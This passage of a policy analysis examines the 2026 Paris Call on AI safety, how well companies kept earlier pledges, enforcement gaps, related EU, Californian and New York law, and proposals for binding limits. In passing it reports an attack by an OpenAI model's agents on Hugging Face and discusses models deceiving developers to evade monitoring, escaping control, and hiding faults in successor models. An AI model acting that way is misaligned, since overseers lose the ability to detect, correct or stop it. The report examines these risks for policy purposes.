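Companies have most often kept promises to publish general information about products already on sale and to join a group or initiative. They have done much worse on promises to reveal bad news, share information with governments or give a safety team real power. The table pairs promises in the Paris Call with the closest questions that Wang and colleagues asked, so the matches are approximate.

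| Paris Call promise | Closest White House question | Companies with a point, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of capabilities | Does it report capabilities? | 16 |
| Disclosure of limitations | Does it report limitations? | 12 |
| Information sharing among companies | Does it share non-public information with other companies? | 9 |
| Support for independent evaluation | Does it use outside red teams? | 8 |
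| Internal red-teaming | Does it use internal red teams? | 7 |
| Publication of evaluation findings | Does it report safety evaluations? | 5 |
| Early warning to governments | Does it share non-public information with governments? | 2 |
| Governance with independent oversight | Does it empower its trust and safety team? | 2 |

The Paris promise to disclose capabilities and limitations is therefore the one companies are most likely to keep. They may be slower to disclose "known risks", which the same promise covers, because doing so doesn't help sales. Companies are also asked to publish evaluation findings in a planned public repository, but it has no deadline like the one that seems to have worked after Seoul.

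Whether companies will follow through on independent evaluation is harder to predict. Half of them had used outside red teams, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had already used it widely internally.

None of the 30 questions covers the promise to build shutdown mechanisms. It most resembles the promise to protect model weights, because both depend on internal systems that outsiders cannot see. At most six of the 16 companies had published any evidence that they were protecting model weights as promised.

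## What happens if a signatory breaks its word?

The Paris Call sets no penalty for signatories that break their promises, and it assigns nobody to check whether they keep them. However, the European Union and California have turned some of the same promises into law, and companies that break those laws can be fined. At the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that would go well beyond the Call.

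### Who would notice a broken promise?

The text on Government.nl sets no deadline, creates no secretariat and schedules no follow-up meeting. The signatories want "tangible and immediate results" but set no date for reporting them. They leave supervision to national authorities.

The signatories come closest to enforcement in a sentence about "clear incentives" that can encourage companies to put safety first from the design phase. They don't specify any incentives, but a government might, for example, offer a tax credit for safety research or prefer careful companies when it buys software. The only consequence for a company that behaved badly would be missing out on the reward.

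If a signatory had no working way to stop its internal agents, an employee could report this to one of the nine governments once that government had opened a whistleblower channel. The government could press the company privately or criticise it publicly, but it would have no agreed procedure for investigating the complaint or removing the company from the list of signatories.

Bad publicity is the main sanction. It works best for promises that outsiders can check, such as the public repository of test results, and worst for those that depend on a company's internal systems.

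The signatories also set no conditions for joining later, so a company could sign without showing that it already meets any of the commitments.

### The British plan for a "Manchester Compact"

The most important follow-up so far is Britain's plan to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the evening of the Paris meeting. The plan is older than the Paris Call, since *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an "honest broker".

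Burnham gave details on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
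- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three overlap heavily with the Paris Call, although the announcement does not mention it. The second is firmer than its Paris equivalent, because the Paris signatories only "recognize the value" of better incident reporting. Burnham's main worry is that AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, a subject the Paris signatories did not address directly.

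The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If the British government formally recognised these standards, the Paris Call's promise to comply with national standards would cover them, even without any G20 agreement.

A strong agreement is hard to reach in the G20 because the group works by consensus and its members include the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call. Five of the nine governments that signed (Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) are not members. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would be easier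 to assemble but might leave out the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Google did not sign in Paris, so the British plan might bring in a major developer that the French one did not.

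Britain is putting off its own AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement first, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks take two years and produce another voluntary text, Britain will have spent those years without a dedicated AI law.

A separate cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office describes the bill as covering organisations that suffer attacks, so it apparently would not require an AI developer to report an attack by its own agents.

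### Does the Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French think tank that works on preventing major risks from AI, criticized the lack of an inspector and of shared risk limits, Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting. The two complaints are connected, because an inspector would need an agreed limit to measure a company against, and a company could ignore a limit that nobody checked.

Months earlier, CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* had called for binding commitments, risk thresholds, disclosure required by statute and evaluation that does not depend on companies' goodwill. It compared AI with banking before the financial crisis. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that financial products had become too complex even for their creators to understand. Risk had moved to institutions that supervisors were not watching,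 while executives earned more for short-term results than for long-term stability.

The comparison with banks before the 2008 financial crisis holds up well for incentives. A bank that refused to sell risky products in 2006 lost business to banks that sold them, much as a developer that delays a launch loses business now. The comparison is weaker on supervision, because banks already had regulators with legal powers. The crisis happened anyway, which suggests that rules and inspections are not enough if they cover the wrong things.

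CeSIA has made similar complaints about other texts. More than 80 countries sent delegations to the New Delhi summit, but CeSIA's newsletter on it, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), criticised the summit's declaration for being voluntary.

The organisers' case for the Call rests on its breadth and speed. In a post that Stanciuc reproduced, President Macron wrote that the participants shared the same diagnosis and had to act together, and that he wanted AI to be progress for all, "avec une sécurité garantie par l’engagement de chacun" (with security guaranteed by everyone's commitment). "Guaranteed" is too strong, because the Call has no enforcement. But a treaty with inspectors would have taken years to negotiate, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI might not have supported it.

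Some safety organisations signed the Call, including LawZero and SaferAI. The Canadian list does not give their reasons. They may have thought that a weak agreement was a useful first step, and signing it does not stop them from campaigning for a law. SaferAI's researchers had complained that companies' safety frameworks were too vague for outsiders to check. The common evaluation framework promised in Paris would help with that if the signatories build it.

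CeSIA and the signatories may agree on what a good system would look like but disagree about whether a weak text makes a strong one more likely. The Seoul commitments are some evidence that it can, since California's SB 53 later built on them, but a government can also point to a pledge as a reason not to legislate. The Paris Call will look much better if its signatories use it to write standards than if they only cite it in later declarations.

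### Which promises are already law?

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A company that refused to sign the Code of Practice, such as Meta, has to show its compliance in another way.

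California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, takes much the same approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

| | Paris Call | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
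| Risk management | Common framework, not yet written | Developers assess and reduce systemic risks; the Code adds a safety framework | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Similar to California |
| Outside evaluation | Developers support it "where appropriate" | Required by the Code, with exceptions | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not hire any | Similar to California |
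| Incident reports | Signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels | EU law protects people who report breaches | Protection for staff who work on severe risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No dedicated rule |
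| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in late 2026 | Signed in November | Fines possible since August 2026 | In force | Not yet in force |

A developer with annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but $1 million for a single violation in California. The Californian fine is small compared with the revenue from a successful launch, so California's law depends more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to face the state's attorney general in court.

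The European Commission also has powers that no government gained in Paris. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses. These powers are less useful against a model that a company uses only internally in another country.

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, requiring large developers to cover its risks in their frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. But it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified under that heading. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher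 risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident met either condition.

The European Code gives companies five days to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was hurt. This rule fits the attack on Hugging Face better, though a company might argue that a model it has not released is not yet on the European market. The Paris Call's broad wording on "AI control incidents" could fill these gaps if the signatories turned it into a duty with a deadline.

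The promise on shutdown mechanisms has the least legal backing. None of the three laws clearly requires a developer to be able to stop every copy of a general-purpose model that it controls. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a full shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

California's law applies to Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller signatories, such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, may fall below the law's thresholds, so the Paris promises may be their only commitments on some of these subjects.

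### How can a voluntary promise gain legal force?

#### Consumer law

A company that advertises a promise and then breaks it may be deceiving its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

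This route is also slow. The case took eight years, which is a very long time in AI development. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it has to get an order and then catch the company breaking it.

European consumer law comes closer to covering pledges directly. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, breaking a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if three conditions hold:

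1. The company's commitment is firm and not just an aspiration.
2. Someone can verify whether the company has kept it.
3. The company has told consumers that the code binds it.

The breach must also be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. A court would first have to accept that the Paris Call is a code of conduct, which is uncertain.

If a signatory broke its word, the wording of the pledge would matter a great deal. "Commit to disclose" known risks is probably firm enough to support a case, whereas "recognize the importance" of red-teaming is not. If a company's website told customers that it disclosed all known risks, as promised in Paris, and leaked records showed that it had hidden one, a regulator would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker if the company had never mentioned the Paris Call to customers, which gives cautious companies a reason to sign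 pledges without publicizing them.

SB 53 avoids some of these problems. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks, whether or not a consumer relied on the statement. A developer that falsely claims to have a working shutdown mechanism could therefore break California law, even though the law does not require the mechanism.

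#### Procurement

Governments can also put promises into contracts. Suppose the Dutch government wants an AI system to help process tax returns. It could require the supplier to provide an independent evaluation, report incidents within two days and show that it can suspend the service within an hour. A supplier that failed to do any of these would breach the contract, and the government could withhold payment or cancel.

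The nine governments could start doing this without new legislation, and if they all used the same terms, a developer would have to prepare the evidence only once. But the contracts would bind only companies that want government work. EU procurement law also requires contract conditions to relate to the purchase, so a government buying tax software would struggle to impose rules on the supplier's unreleased research models.

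#### A later statute

Legislation is the most reliable way to enforce a commitment because it also covers companies that never made one. California's SB 53 turned the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into a legal requirement. Each company still writes its own framework, but breaking it can now be illegal. Because a weak framework is easier to obey, such a law may encourage companies to promise less.

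### The proposals for binding limits

On 30 November, three weeks after taking part in the Paris meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published proposals for the US Congress. According to VandeHei and Allen, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to help build the next one. He also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. He argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

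The waiting period is the most original part. A model that helps design its successor could pass on an unnoticed fault, and the successor might be better at hiding it. Two or three months would give evaluators time to look for such a fault first. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly they can work. A fixed period may also be too long for a small improvement and too short for a very large one.

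On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their plan would supply the shared thresholds that the Paris Call lacks, but it requires a way to measure intelligence relative to humans and someone to judge the proof. If companies did the judging themselves, the plan would have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

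Neither company's position was entirely new. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body that could set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei went furthest, comparing the agency he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

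Companies can take some of these steps without a law. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. This is better evidence of restraint than a signature, because Anthropic presumably gave something up by waiting. But no competitor had to do the same, which is why Amodei argues for legislation.

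David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests, often by keeping out competitors. Sacks argued that audits and similar requirements are fixed costs, which a large laboratory with one family of models can easily absorb. A small firm that adapts many models for different business customers might have to pay them repeatedly.

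He is right about the economics of fixed costs, and companies that ask for regulation of their own industry deserve some suspicion. But the objection depends on who would be covered. The plans Constantin described targeted the small class of most powerful models, and a law could exempt small firms with a revenue threshold like California's. The accusation also fits poorly with the waiting period, which would most affect developers, including Anthropic, whose newest models are good enough to speed up their research.

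VandeHei and Allen report a different reply, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those people can download and strip of their safeguards. This makes Sacks's objection harder to answer, because if small models are dangerous enough to regulate, the exemption that would protect small firms is no longer safe, and lawmakers have to decide who pays for the testing. Public funding for evaluators would reduce the burden on small firms.
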